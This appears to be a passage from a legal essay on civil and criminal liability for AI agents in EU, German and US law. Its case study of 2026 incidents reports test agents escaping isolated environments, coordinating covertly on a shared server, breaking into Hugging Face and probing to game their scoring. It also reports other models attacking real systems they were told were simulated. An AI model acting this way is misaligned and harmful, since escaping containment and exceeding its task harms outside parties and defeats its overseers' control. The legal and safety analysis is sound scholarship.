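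If a country is late in putting the Directive into national law, an injured person there generally cannot enforce it against a private company. Courts must still interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the state may owe damages for its delay. Januschewsky advises Austrian software makers to prepare as if the new law already applied, which is sensible because countries may not make their rules stricter or more lenient than the Directive unless it allows them to. Britain and Switzerland, which are outside the EU, have statutes modelled on the 1985 rules, but companies there must follow the new rules when they sell to EU customers.

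### What makes an agent defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers the product's foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users and the other products likely to be connected to it. Foreseeable uses include those involving ordinary inattention, such as a pharmacist clicking "yes" without reading. A warning does not make a dangerous product safe, so a developer cannot protect itself with a notice that its agent may make mistakes.

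The court must also consider how a product's ability to learn after release affects its safety. According to the Directive's preamble, which guides courts in interpreting it, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. For compensation, this closes much of the responsibility gap that Matthias described, because a developer can no longer answer a claim by saying that the agent learned the harmful behaviour on its own.

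Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after release, for example because the owner rewired a toaster. This defence is not available when the defect comes from software under the manufacturer's control, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates, so a hosted agent stays under its developer's control until the developer switches it off.

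The position is less clear for published weights. The developer can still offer a corrected version, which looks like control, but cannot make anyone install it. The preamble excuses a manufacturer when an owner fails to install a security update, and a court would probably apply the same reasoning when someone keeps running an old copy of a model. This excuse is not available to a developer that never offered a correction.

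The Directive makes the manufacturer pay if the lack of an update causes harm, though it does not itself oblige anyone to supply updates. Criminal product liability, by contrast, can punish the individuals who failed to act. Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

### Proving the case

The family still has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them. With an AI agent, it might be unable to do so without the developer's records. If the family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible, the court must therefore order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. Judges must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and they can protect trade secrets. But they can also require a company to compile new documents from its data and present them in an understandable form.

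The court presumes that the agent was defective in any of three situations:

- The developer fails to disclose evidence as required.
- The agent violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The agent obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use, as a glass bottle does when it explodes.

If a defect is established and the harm is typical of such a defect, the court also presumes the causal link. Under a broader rule, when the evidence is still too complex after disclosure, the family only has to show that a defect or the causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and adds that a claimant need not explain how the AI system works. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions.

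The outcome can differ greatly from that of a criminal trial. In the earlier example, the skipped allergy test would have prevented about three of the four deaths a year. On the prevailing view, a German criminal court would have to acquit the developer of all four. Under the Directive, a 75% chance that the test would have saved a given patient should be enough to make the causal link likely, so the developer would probably have to compensate all four families, including the one whose relative would have died anyway. That is somewhat unfair to the developer, but denying all four claims would be worse, because three families would get nothing for deaths the developer could have prevented.

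The presumption that a product is defective if it breaks safety rules has less force for now, because the EU has postponed some of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including logging. Once the logging duties apply, a system that cannot keep the required logs will be presumed defective.

The DIHK, which represents German chambers of commerce, told parliament that the government's bill went further on disclosure and proof than the Directive required and would create disproportionate paperwork. Compiling evidence can be expensive for a small firm. But without disclosure, the companies that recorded least about their agents would be the hardest to sue.

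### Losses that the Directive leaves out

Only individuals can claim for their losses under the Directive, though an insurer that has paid a victim may take over the claim. The Directive also covers only certain kinds of damage.

| Loss caused by an agent | Can the victim claim under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| Death or bodily injury | Yes |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to a laptop used for work and at home | Yes |
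| Damage to a machine used only for work | No |
| Deletion of family photographs | Yes, unless the owner can restore them free of charge |
| Deletion of a freelancer's work files | No |
| Money lost in a bad trade or a mistaken payment | No |
| Breach of privacy or discrimination | No |

The rule for data is narrower than the rule for property. If an agent ruins a freelancer's laptop and erases her files, she can claim for the laptop if she also used it privately, but not for any files she used for work, even if she also used them privately. According to the preamble, the legislators wanted to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

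*Pure economic loss* is financial loss that does not result from an injury or from damage to property or data. Someone who loses wages because an agent injured her can recover them, but someone who loses the same amount because an agent cancelled her contract cannot. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, a bank that leaves customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is strictly liable for injuries to people but not for pure economic loss.

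These exclusions matter more for agents than for most products. An office agent is far more likely to lose money, delete business records or break into a company's network than to injure anyone. Carelessly destroying data is not a crime in Germany either, so if an agent wipes a firm's records, there may be neither a crime nor a claim under the Directive.

In other respects the Directive favours victims. They no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage themselves. Countries cannot cap a company's total liability, and a company cannot exclude its liability in its terms of service. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product's release, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

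### The withdrawn directive and what remains of fault

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on fault. It would not have made anyone strictly liable. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant showed that a defendant had breached a duty of care, courts would also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach led to the AI system's harmful output. Law360, a legal news service, dates the proposal's withdrawal to 11 February 2025.

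The Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability rules because it wanted to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Members of the European Parliament argued about the decision again in October 2026, after the summer's break-ins. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in somebody's house, for which everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook.

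Neither argument is quite right. The AI Act lets authorities fine companies, but it does not give an injured person a right to damages. And under the new Directive, a company whose agent burns somebody's house down already has to pay, as the maker of the charger does. Van Sparrentak's call for liability during development and testing is stronger. The Directive exempts a manufacturer that has neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and this exemption may cover an agent that escapes from a test. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also includes harm during testing among the questions that recent incidents have raised.

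National fault law must therefore deal with deployers, most losses suffered by businesses, and harm from unreleased models. German law gives claimants some help. In 1968 the Federal Court of Justice ruled on the claim of a farmer whose chickens had died after a vet injected them with a contaminated vaccine. It held that once a claimant proves that a defective product caused the damage, the manufacturer must prove that it was not at fault. This rule also protects businesses, and a German appeal court has treated the deletion of data on a customer's hard disk as damage to the customer's property. It is less certain that deleting a customer's data from a rented server would also count, because the server belongs to somebody else.

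A business that has lost only money has more difficulty recovering damages. Germany's general negligence rule does not cover purely financial loss, so the business needs a contract with the defendant or a more specific rule in its favour. A bank's customer has such a contract, but a stranger harmed by the bank's AI agent does not. Recovery is easier in France, where the general rule on fault does not exclude purely financial loss. The Directive's presumptions do not apply to these claims in either country, so a victim's chances depend heavily on where the case is heard.

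### Defective design in American law

American product liability is mostly state law. Courts distinguish a manufacturing defect, in which one item departs from its design, from a *design defect*, which affects every item made to that design. They can also hold a manufacturer liable for inadequate warnings. Because copies of an AI model are identical, a lawsuit over an agent's behaviour will usually concern its design.

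US courts use two tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. Under the *consumer-expectations test*, a design is defective if it makes the product less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the *risk-utility test*, courts weigh the dangers of the design against its benefits and the cost of a safer one. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential statement of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1998, adopts a version of the second test. The claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

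California's rule is easier on claimants. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the state's supreme court held that a claimant may succeed under either test. If she shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

The family in the pharmacy case could propose an agent that reads allergy records or asks a pharmacist to confirm each substitution. Both changes are cheap and would leave the agent useful. An alternative is much harder to propose if the agent had these safeguards but misread an entry, because nobody knows how to build a language model that never misreads anything. The family might then suggest that a person approve every step. The developer would answer that such a system is a different product and no longer an agent, and the claim could well fail under the Restatement.

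US law also limits claims for financial loss. In 1986 the Supreme Court held in a shipping case that a manufacturer does not owe product liability damages when a defective product harms only itself and causes economic loss. State courts mostly follow a similar rule. Unlike the Directive, US law generally lets a business claim for damage to its other property.

### Is an AI system a product in the United States?

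The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property and includes other things only if their distribution and use are similar. American courts have therefore had to decide whether software is more like a machine or a book.

In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected claims by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested in passing that software that fails to work as designed might be one. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a murder victim's mother sued the foundation that had developed an algorithm to help New Jersey judges decide whom to release before trial. A released defendant had been accused of the murder. Another appeals court held that the algorithm was not a product, partly because nobody distributed it commercially and partly because it provided information and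 recommendations.

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother sued Google and Character Technologies, which made the app. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of her claims. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. She also let a claim proceed against Google as the maker of a component, so developers who supply models to other firms could face similar claims.

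The ruling has limited authority because the judge decided only that the case could continue, her decision does not bind other courts, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 before any appeal court could review it. Her distinction between design and expression is also difficult to apply to a language model, whose designers work largely by shaping what it expresses. The distinction is easier to apply to agents, because placing an order or deleting a file is an action, and a developer would struggle to present either as the expression of an idea.

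Whether software counts as a product matters less when it is built into something that clearly is one, such as a car. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one third at fault for a 2019 crash in which a car using Autopilot killed a young woman. The jury assigned the other two thirds to the driver, who had been reaching for his phone, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

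Congress could settle the matter by passing the AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court for defective design and inadequate warnings. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027. A narrower California law, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

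### How strict is strict liability?

Even if the pharmacy agent's developer had run the allergy test and made every reasonable repair, about one patient a year would still die. Under fully strict liability, the developer would pay for that death too. In practice, the family may lose its case because the agent was not defective.

The risk-utility test weighs nearly the same factors as the doctrine of permitted risk. An earlier American restatement, published in 1965, made the resemblance explicit by describing some products as "unavoidably unsafe". Its example was the rabies vaccine, which could have severe side effects but protected people from a dreadful death. Such a vaccine was not defective if its makers prepared it properly and gave adequate warnings. Binding had defended permitted risk in much the same way.

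European judges disagree about whether this kind of balancing belongs in the definition of a defect. In 2001 an English judge, applying the 1985 rules, ruled on blood transfusions that had infected patients with hepatitis C. Doctors knew that some blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test for it. The judge held that the blood was defective because the public expected clean blood, and refused to consider whether anyone could have avoided the infections. In 2016 another English judge rejected that approach in a case about a broken artificial hip. He held that courts may consider a product's benefits and the cost of making it safer. The German airbag ruling is closer to the second judge's view, since it required only safety measures that were technically possible and reasonable.

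The new Directive does not settle this dispute. It does not mention cost or benefit among the factors a court must consider, but it requires the court to consider all the circumstances. Patients may be entitled to expect that an agent will never order a drug that their records warn against. But a court would probably compare an agent that handles thousands of complicated orders with a careful pharmacist or with other agents. The court would then find the agent safe enough unless somebody could have made it safer at a reasonable cost.

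A developer whose agent was defective can still use the *development risk defence* if it proves that the defect was undiscoverable at the most advanced level of knowledge accessible to anyone. Its own ignorance is not enough. In a 1997 case about Britain's version of the defence, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice said it would be unrealistic to expect a European manufacturer to know of a study published only in Chinese, in a local journal in Manchuria. AI researchers usually post their papers online in English, so few published findings are inaccessible in this way. But if a laboratory discovers a danger and keeps it secret, its competitors may still be able to use the defence.

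The defence is also narrower for products that stay under their manufacturer's control. The preamble refers to the state of knowledge throughout the period of control, so the developer of a hosted agent should lose the defence once science has made the defect discoverable. The article is ambiguous, because it refers to the time of release *or* the period of control. A developer could argue that it only has to prove the defect was undiscoverable at release, though that reading would make the reference to continuing control almost pointless.

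Another limit on the defence comes from a 1995 decision of the Federal Court of Justice about a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a tiny crack. The bottler argued that no available inspection could reliably find such cracks. The court rejected the defence because the danger of cracked bottles was well known, even if nobody could tell which bottle would burst. The same reasoning should apply to agents. Developers know that agents sometimes ignore instructions, so a developer cannot call this failure undiscoverable because it could not predict which instruction an agent would ignore. The defence may still protect a developer whose agent fails in a way that no researcher had reason to look for.

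Unlike a defendant in a criminal trial, the developer must prove this defence. Countries can abolish it for particular types of product if the public interest justifies doing so, and may keep older exclusions. Finland and Luxembourg, for example, excluded it altogether under the 1985 rules. A government could therefore make developers of AI agents pay for undiscoverable defects, but under the Directive victims would still have to show that the agent was defective. To compensate the family of the patient who dies despite every reasonable precaution, the government would need a separate rule that does not depend on a defect, like Germany's rule for keepers of cars.

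## The 2026 agent break-ins taken through each test

Unlike the pharmacy agent example, the break-ins of 2026 really happened. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to do it, and OpenAI did not connect them with the attack until a week after it ended.

### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent received a piece of software to attack in a closed environment without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally keep its models from carrying out cyberattacks so it could measure the most they could do.

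Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared server, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

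Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the server. When agents could not succeed honestly, they looked for ways to fool the scoring software. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Their instructions allowed them to use only one specified flaw in the target software, and their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack on Hugging Face as outside their task.

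Between 11 and 13 July the agents used passwords and access keys that other people had left exposed online, along with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. They downloaded four private collections of the company's code. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, by Hugging Face's account, they also reached five customer datasets.

A court could learn a great deal about the agents from METR's report, but much less about OpenAI. METR agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The main source on the conduct of OpenAI's staff is the company's own technical report. OpenAI had an interest in presenting itself well, so the passages that count against it are the most convincing.

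### The warnings

OpenAI gives this sequence of events:

- **8 May.** An agent in training tried to reach the internet through the shared server and failed.
- **13 May.** Another agent, which had permission to browse the internet, used an exposed Hugging Face access key to look for a file.
- **26 May.** Agents got onto the internet through the server. Around then, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access.
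- **27 June.** A security alarm went off. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- **4–5 July.** The agents' activity brought the server down. Staff discovered that someone had gained an administrator's control over it, and took it offline.
- **7 July.** After closing the gaps they knew about, staff resumed the cybersecurity tests.
- **8 July.** Agents reached the internet again, through a flaw in the server software that nobody had known about.
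- **16 July.** Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in.
- **19–20 July.** An alarm about OpenAI's own systems led staff to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face. They stopped the test.

The company says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know in early July how significant the agents' messages were. It also concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

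### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in a San Francisco court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes two state laws. The Unfair Competition Law, which begins at section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public authorities act against a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares.

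Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about how closely it watched its tests. He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had disclosed only 27 of these incidents. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists some of the other organisations affected, including the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. In some cases the agents accessed employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

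The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay any money it obtained improperly and give up the resulting profits. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If every one of 80 incidents were a single violation by both defendants, the penalty would be only

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

The penalty could be far larger if the court counts misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, largely because the company had made so many misleading statements about its pelvic mesh implants.

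OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

Bonta and OpenAI give different accounts of how the company found out. Bonta writes that OpenAI itself claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. In its technical report, OpenAI instead credits its own alarm of 19 July and says that Hugging Face helped confirm the link the next day. Neither account helps OpenAI much, because the attack had already ended on 13 July.

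Bonta does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended a break-in, or identify the employee who was careless. A German prosecutor would have to do at least one of these, and usually both.

### The Hugging Face facts under German law

Suppose OpenAI had run the same tests in Germany and a prosecutor was looking for somebody to charge. Each step below is marked *clear* if the prosecutor should win it, *arguable* if it could go either way, and *failing* if the prosecutor should lose.

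**Is there an offence?** So far, this test is not met. The computer offences all require intent, so the prosecutor's best chance is to show conditional intent. Whoever decided to resume the tests on 7 July may have known that agents had taken over a server, and might have accepted that they would break into somebody else's. But staff had just closed the gaps they knew about, which suggests that they trusted the repairs. The staff on call on 27 June are in a weaker position because they let a suspicious test continue. But the activity they had traced was inside OpenAI's own network, and a prosecutor would have to show that they accepted an attack on outsiders. Without an offence, the company would normally not face an administrative fine either.

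The criminal case would probably end here. The other steps still matter because a civil court would ask much the same questions about fault, and a legislature could make careless break-ins a crime.

**Was the harm foreseeable?** The harm was clearly foreseeable, at least to the company's specialists on 7 July. By then agents had escaped onto the internet, used other people's access keys and taken control of a server. German law requires foresight only of the harm and its broad course, so it was enough to foresee that agents built to break into computers might break into the wrong ones. Nobody had to predict that hundreds of agents would organise themselves on a message board. The harm can therefore be foreseeable even if the particular attack was unexpected. OpenAI calls it an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents to coincide,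 and one of the investigators published an essay in Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

**Was the risk forbidden?** This is arguable, though the prosecutor has the better case. In OpenAI's favour, developers need to know how dangerous a model is before they release it, so testing for danger is useful, and switching off the safeguards is part of the test. OpenAI can also say that it repaired every flaw it had found, and that the agents then used one unknown even to the server's manufacturer.

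The prosecutor answers that a careful tester would not have relied so heavily on one barrier after agents had already got past it. Hugging Face gained nothing from the test, which is a reason to demand more care. OpenAI could also have monitored the agents with a second model it offers its customers, which reviews an agent's risky actions. When the company later applied this reviewer to records of the attack, it found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. If the reviewer had alerted staff but blocked nothing, OpenAI could still have measured what the agents could do while somebody watched them.

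**Did the forbidden risk produce the harm?** This is arguable too. An attack on an outsider is the danger that containment has to prevent, and the agents' own choices do not break the chain of causation. The exposed passwords do not break it either, because a developer must expect ordinary carelessness from strangers. OpenAI's training may also have contributed. The company found that agents had sometimes earned rewards for probing systems they were supposed to leave alone, and that such probing increased during one of the research model's training runs.

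The prosecutor would have difficulty proving that proper care would almost certainly have prevented the attack. If OpenAI had built a stronger barrier, the agents might have found an unknown flaw in it too. The prosecutor should therefore concentrate on supervision. The agents reached the internet on 8 July and first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, so staff who received prompt warnings would have had about three days to stop the test.

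**Could each person rely on the others?** This is arguable and depends on the defendant. One team had noticed the messages and internet access in May, the responders in late June had seen the network activity, and the leaders did not understand what the messages meant. Under the rules from the Cologne archive case, they should have told each other what they knew. An engineer who resumed the tests because the responders had told her the gaps were closed could probably rely on them, but a manager who knew about both the escape in May and the takeover in June could not. If nobody knew about both, the prosecutor would have to find out whose job it was to connect them, and might fail.

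**Was there a duty to stop?** OpenAI certainly had a duty to stop, since it had created the danger and could switch its agents off, but it is arguable whether a breach of that duty caused the harm. Stopping the June test on 27 June, when OpenAI decided to continue it, might have made no difference, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to tests that started after the July repairs. It would have helped only if the people who stopped the test had gone on to investigate the messages. The failure to notice anything between 8 and 13 July is more important than the decision to continue, because a developer that has just restarted such a test has every reason to watch it closely. Once staff understood what had happened, they acted quickly. They ended the test on 20 July, and five days later OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model.

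Whether Hugging Face could claim compensation from OpenAI is arguable. The new product liability rules do not help companies. Under Germany's general negligence rule, Hugging Face would have to show more than financial loss. The agents copied files rather than destroying them, so the cost of investigating the attack and replacing passwords may count only as financial loss. Germany's Trade Secrets Act of 2019 looks more promising. It makes a person liable for *negligently* obtaining a trade secret through unauthorised access to files, provided the owner took reasonable steps to protect it. Private code could well be a trade secret, but OpenAI would reply that it never really obtained the code, because its agents took it without anyone's knowledge.

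### If a patient had died

In a hypothetical variation, while looking for passwords, the agents break into a hospital's network instead. The network fails, and a patient who needs emergency surgery dies.

| Step | Hugging Face | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Offence available | Failing | Clear |
| Foreseeable harm | Clear | Arguable |
| Forbidden risk | Arguable | Arguable, with a stronger case |
| Harm produced by that risk | Arguable | Arguable, but harder to prove |
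| No justified reliance on others | Arguable | Arguable |
| Breach of the duty to stop | Arguable | Arguable |
| Compensation | Arguable | Clear if someone was careless |

The prosecutor can now charge negligent homicide, for which carelessness is enough.

A court would probably find a patient's death foreseeable in broad outline, though less easily than a break-in. Agents that gather passwords wherever they can find them may enter almost any network, and the failure of OpenAI's own server on 4 July showed that agents can bring a system down while trying to do something else. But the agents were looking for material about their test, which a hospital is unlikely to have, and the people who ran the test might say that they never thought of patients.

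The danger to life requires stricter precautions, so restarting the test behind a barrier that had already failed is harder to defend. The developer could not excuse itself by saying it trusted the hospital to have a backup system.

Causation may be the prosecutor's biggest problem. In September 2020, criminals encrypted servers at the University Hospital in Düsseldorf, and an ambulance had to take a seriously ill woman to Wuppertal instead, where she died. Prosecutors in Cologne investigated her death as a possible negligent homicide but concluded that she would probably have died even without the delay. A prosecutor in the agents' case would have to prove both that the patient would almost certainly have lived if the network had worked and that careful testing would almost certainly have kept the agents out. The case would be much stronger if the patient had depended on a machine that stopped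 than if the patient had spent an extra half hour in an ambulance.

The family's civil claim is simpler than Hugging Face's, because the general negligence rule protects life. If OpenAI's staff or organisation had been careless, the family could claim for lost financial support and, since 2017, for bereavement. The family would still have to base its claim on fault, because OpenAI never released the research model.

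The people at OpenAI make the same decisions with the same knowledge in both versions, but they face no criminal charge in one and may go to prison in the other. Luck often affects punishment, as when one careless driver hits a pedestrian and another hits nobody. But a driver who runs a red light can expect a fine even if the road is empty. The *Criminal Code* has no general equivalent for someone who carelessly tests a dangerous agent.

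### Models that were told it was a simulation

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment.

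OpenAI's agents went beyond their task. Anthropic's models had instructions to attack, and attacked real targets that their instructions described as simulated. This makes intent harder to prove, even though somebody ordered an attack, because under section 16 of the *Criminal Code* a person who is unaware of a fact that belongs to the offence does not act intentionally. Testers who believe that every target is an imitation are like an actor who fires a real gun that he believes to be a prop. If somebody dies, the actor may be guilty of negligent homicide, but unlawful access to data is not an offence when committed negligently.

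Anthropic's case may be worse than OpenAI's on the question of care. OpenAI's agents found a flaw that nobody knew about, whereas a tester can check beforehand whether a supposedly closed environment has an internet connection. The check takes little effort and is essential when the model has been told to attack, so a court could hardly treat harm from skipping it as a residual risk. If one company ran the model and another set up the network, each could trust the other to do its part, but somebody still had to make sure the connection was off before the test began.

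Anthropic could not rely on a model to stop when it saw signs that the targets were real without having tested whether it would, and a model's bad judgment is one of the dangers that such an environment has to contain. Both points count against an argument Anthropic could make, that a sensible model would have stopped.

### The European Commission's investigations

In early December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The Commission had reportedly asked both companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). Since August the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

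Like Bonta, the Commission can proceed against a company without finding a guilty employee. But the AI Act may not apply. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the tests. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase most naturally describes a planned trial outside the laboratory, not an accidental escape from the laboratory.

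The argument is strongest for OpenAI's research model, which the company never meant to release. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, because if that model was already on sale in Europe in July, the Commission could say that its provider had to manage the model's risks wherever it ran, including in the provider's own tests. But about 95% of the agents ran on the research model, so an investigation limited to GPT-5.6 Sol would leave out most of the attack.

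### Can later developers call a break-in atypical?

Developers who now test or release agents can hardly call a break-in atypical. OpenAI's agents escaped, and METR says Anthropic's agents also got out of closed environments to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

OpenAI's defences conflict on whether the attack was foreseeable. In August it described the attack as the product of a rare combination of events. In November its spokesman said that every major lab had identified the challenge. If the second statement is right, OpenAI and its competitors can hardly call the next break-in unforeseeable. After the German airbag ruling, showing that other companies are just as careless would not help them much either.

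A developer of ordinary office agents has a better argument, since it neither tells its agents to hack nor switches off their safeguards. OpenAI found that using the instructions and software from its products could reduce its agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This is good evidence that the precaution works, but it makes break-ins rarer without making them atypical. If one run in 50 would otherwise lead to a break-in, a hundredfold reduction still leaves 200 break-ins in a million runs. A developer whose agents complete that many runs should expect some break-ins, and a court would ask what it did to detect and stop them.

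Some developers can still call a break-in atypical. For example, the maker of a chatbot with no tools or network access has no particular reason to expect one. That changes once the maker connects the chatbot to a browser and lets it run commands.

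## Proposals for new offences and statutory exemptions

A German prosecutor probably could not have charged OpenAI's staff, because carelessly letting an agent break into a computer is not a crime in Germany. Legislators could change this by making it a crime to release dangerous AI systems without adequate safeguards. Britain and France have passed laws that exempt users of self-driving cars from punishment for the way the car drives and place more responsibility on companies.

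### An offence of unsafe release

Drunk driving is a typical endangerment offence. Under section 316 of the *Criminal Code*, a person who drives while unfit commits a crime even on an empty road. Eric Hilgendorf has suggested a similar offence for manufacturers who put dangerous AI products on the market without adequate safeguards. Sachoulidou discusses a version for systems with an unlimited ability to learn. Many of today's agents might fall outside that wording, because their models change only when the developer updates them.

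Sachoulidou's version does not require anyone to be hurt, whereas Hilgendorf's makes the release a crime that a court can punish only if bodily injury or significant property damage follows. German lawyers call this requirement an *objective condition of punishability*. The harm must occur, but the defendant need not have intended or foreseen it. The offence of taking part in a brawl works the same way. If somebody dies, a court can convict the participants without establishing who struck the fatal blow.

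A group of law professors proposed a more precise offence in 1971, soon after the thalidomide trial ended without a verdict. Under their draft, selling mass-produced medicines without clearance from a testing agency would have carried up to five years in prison. The prosecutor would not have had to prove that the medicine was dangerous. Germany's Medicines Act now contains a similar but milder rule, with a maximum sentence of one year.

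In 2018 a committee reviewing Singapore's penal code proposed two offences for computer programs. One would punish anyone who makes, alters or uses a program so carelessly that it endangers life or is likely to injure someone. The other would punish anyone who has the authority to stop a program that is already misbehaving but knowingly fails to take reasonable steps when it is likely to injure someone, or to endanger or annoy the public. The committee saw no immediate need for either offence, and a later Singapore report recommended limiting new offences to high-risk uses.

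### What the prosecutor would no longer have to prove

The developer who skipped the pharmacy agent's allergy test would probably escape conviction for negligent homicide, because nobody could prove that the test would have saved a particular patient. If releasing the untested agent were itself a crime, the prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone died. Under Hilgendorf's version of the offence, the prosecutor would have to prove that the agent injured a patient, but not that the test would have prevented the injury.

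Fateh-Moghadam points out that Hilgendorf's proposal would still require proof of carelessness, although some accounts suggest that it removes this requirement too. The offence covers only releases without adequate safeguards, so the prosecutor has to show which safeguard was missing and why the developer should have had it.

Existing law may already cover most cases in which an agent injures someone. According to Schiemann's (2025) review of Schäfer's book on AI and criminal law, Schäfer holds that a manufacturer who releases a system without sufficient precautions against wrong decisions will usually be guilty of negligence if such a decision kills or injures a person. The exception is harm that would have happened even if the system had worked perfectly. Schäfer may be too optimistic about what can be proved, but if he is broadly right, a new offence would matter mainly where nobody can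 show that the missing precautions would have prevented the harm, or where the agent harmed only data or money.

Even then, the offence would need careful wording. Neither Hilgendorf's version nor Sachoulidou's clearly covers the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI had not released the research model that most of the agents used. Hilgendorf's would also require an injury or significant property damage, and the agents mainly copied files. Singapore's second offence comes closer because it applies to anyone who can stop a program, whether or not it is on the market. But a prosecutor would have to prove that OpenAI's staff knowingly failed to act, and the company says its leaders did not understand the warnings.

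### Strict liability, endangerment or negligence?

Fateh-Moghadam compares several ways to hold innovators responsible under criminal law. Most German scholars reject strict criminal liability because it violates the guilt principle. He agrees but finds this explanation too general. He argues that the real difficulty is that strict liability would punish people for the results of a risk the law allowed them to take.

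The apparent precedents for punishing people for a risk that turned out badly involve conduct that was already forbidden. In the late 1950s, German lawyers debated whether "risky conduct" should count as a third kind of fault beside intent and negligence, and their example was the brawl, which is forbidden to join. An old maxim held people responsible for everything that followed from an unlawful activity. Someone who carefully releases a useful AI system has done nothing forbidden, so legislators who want to punish the release must first forbid it.

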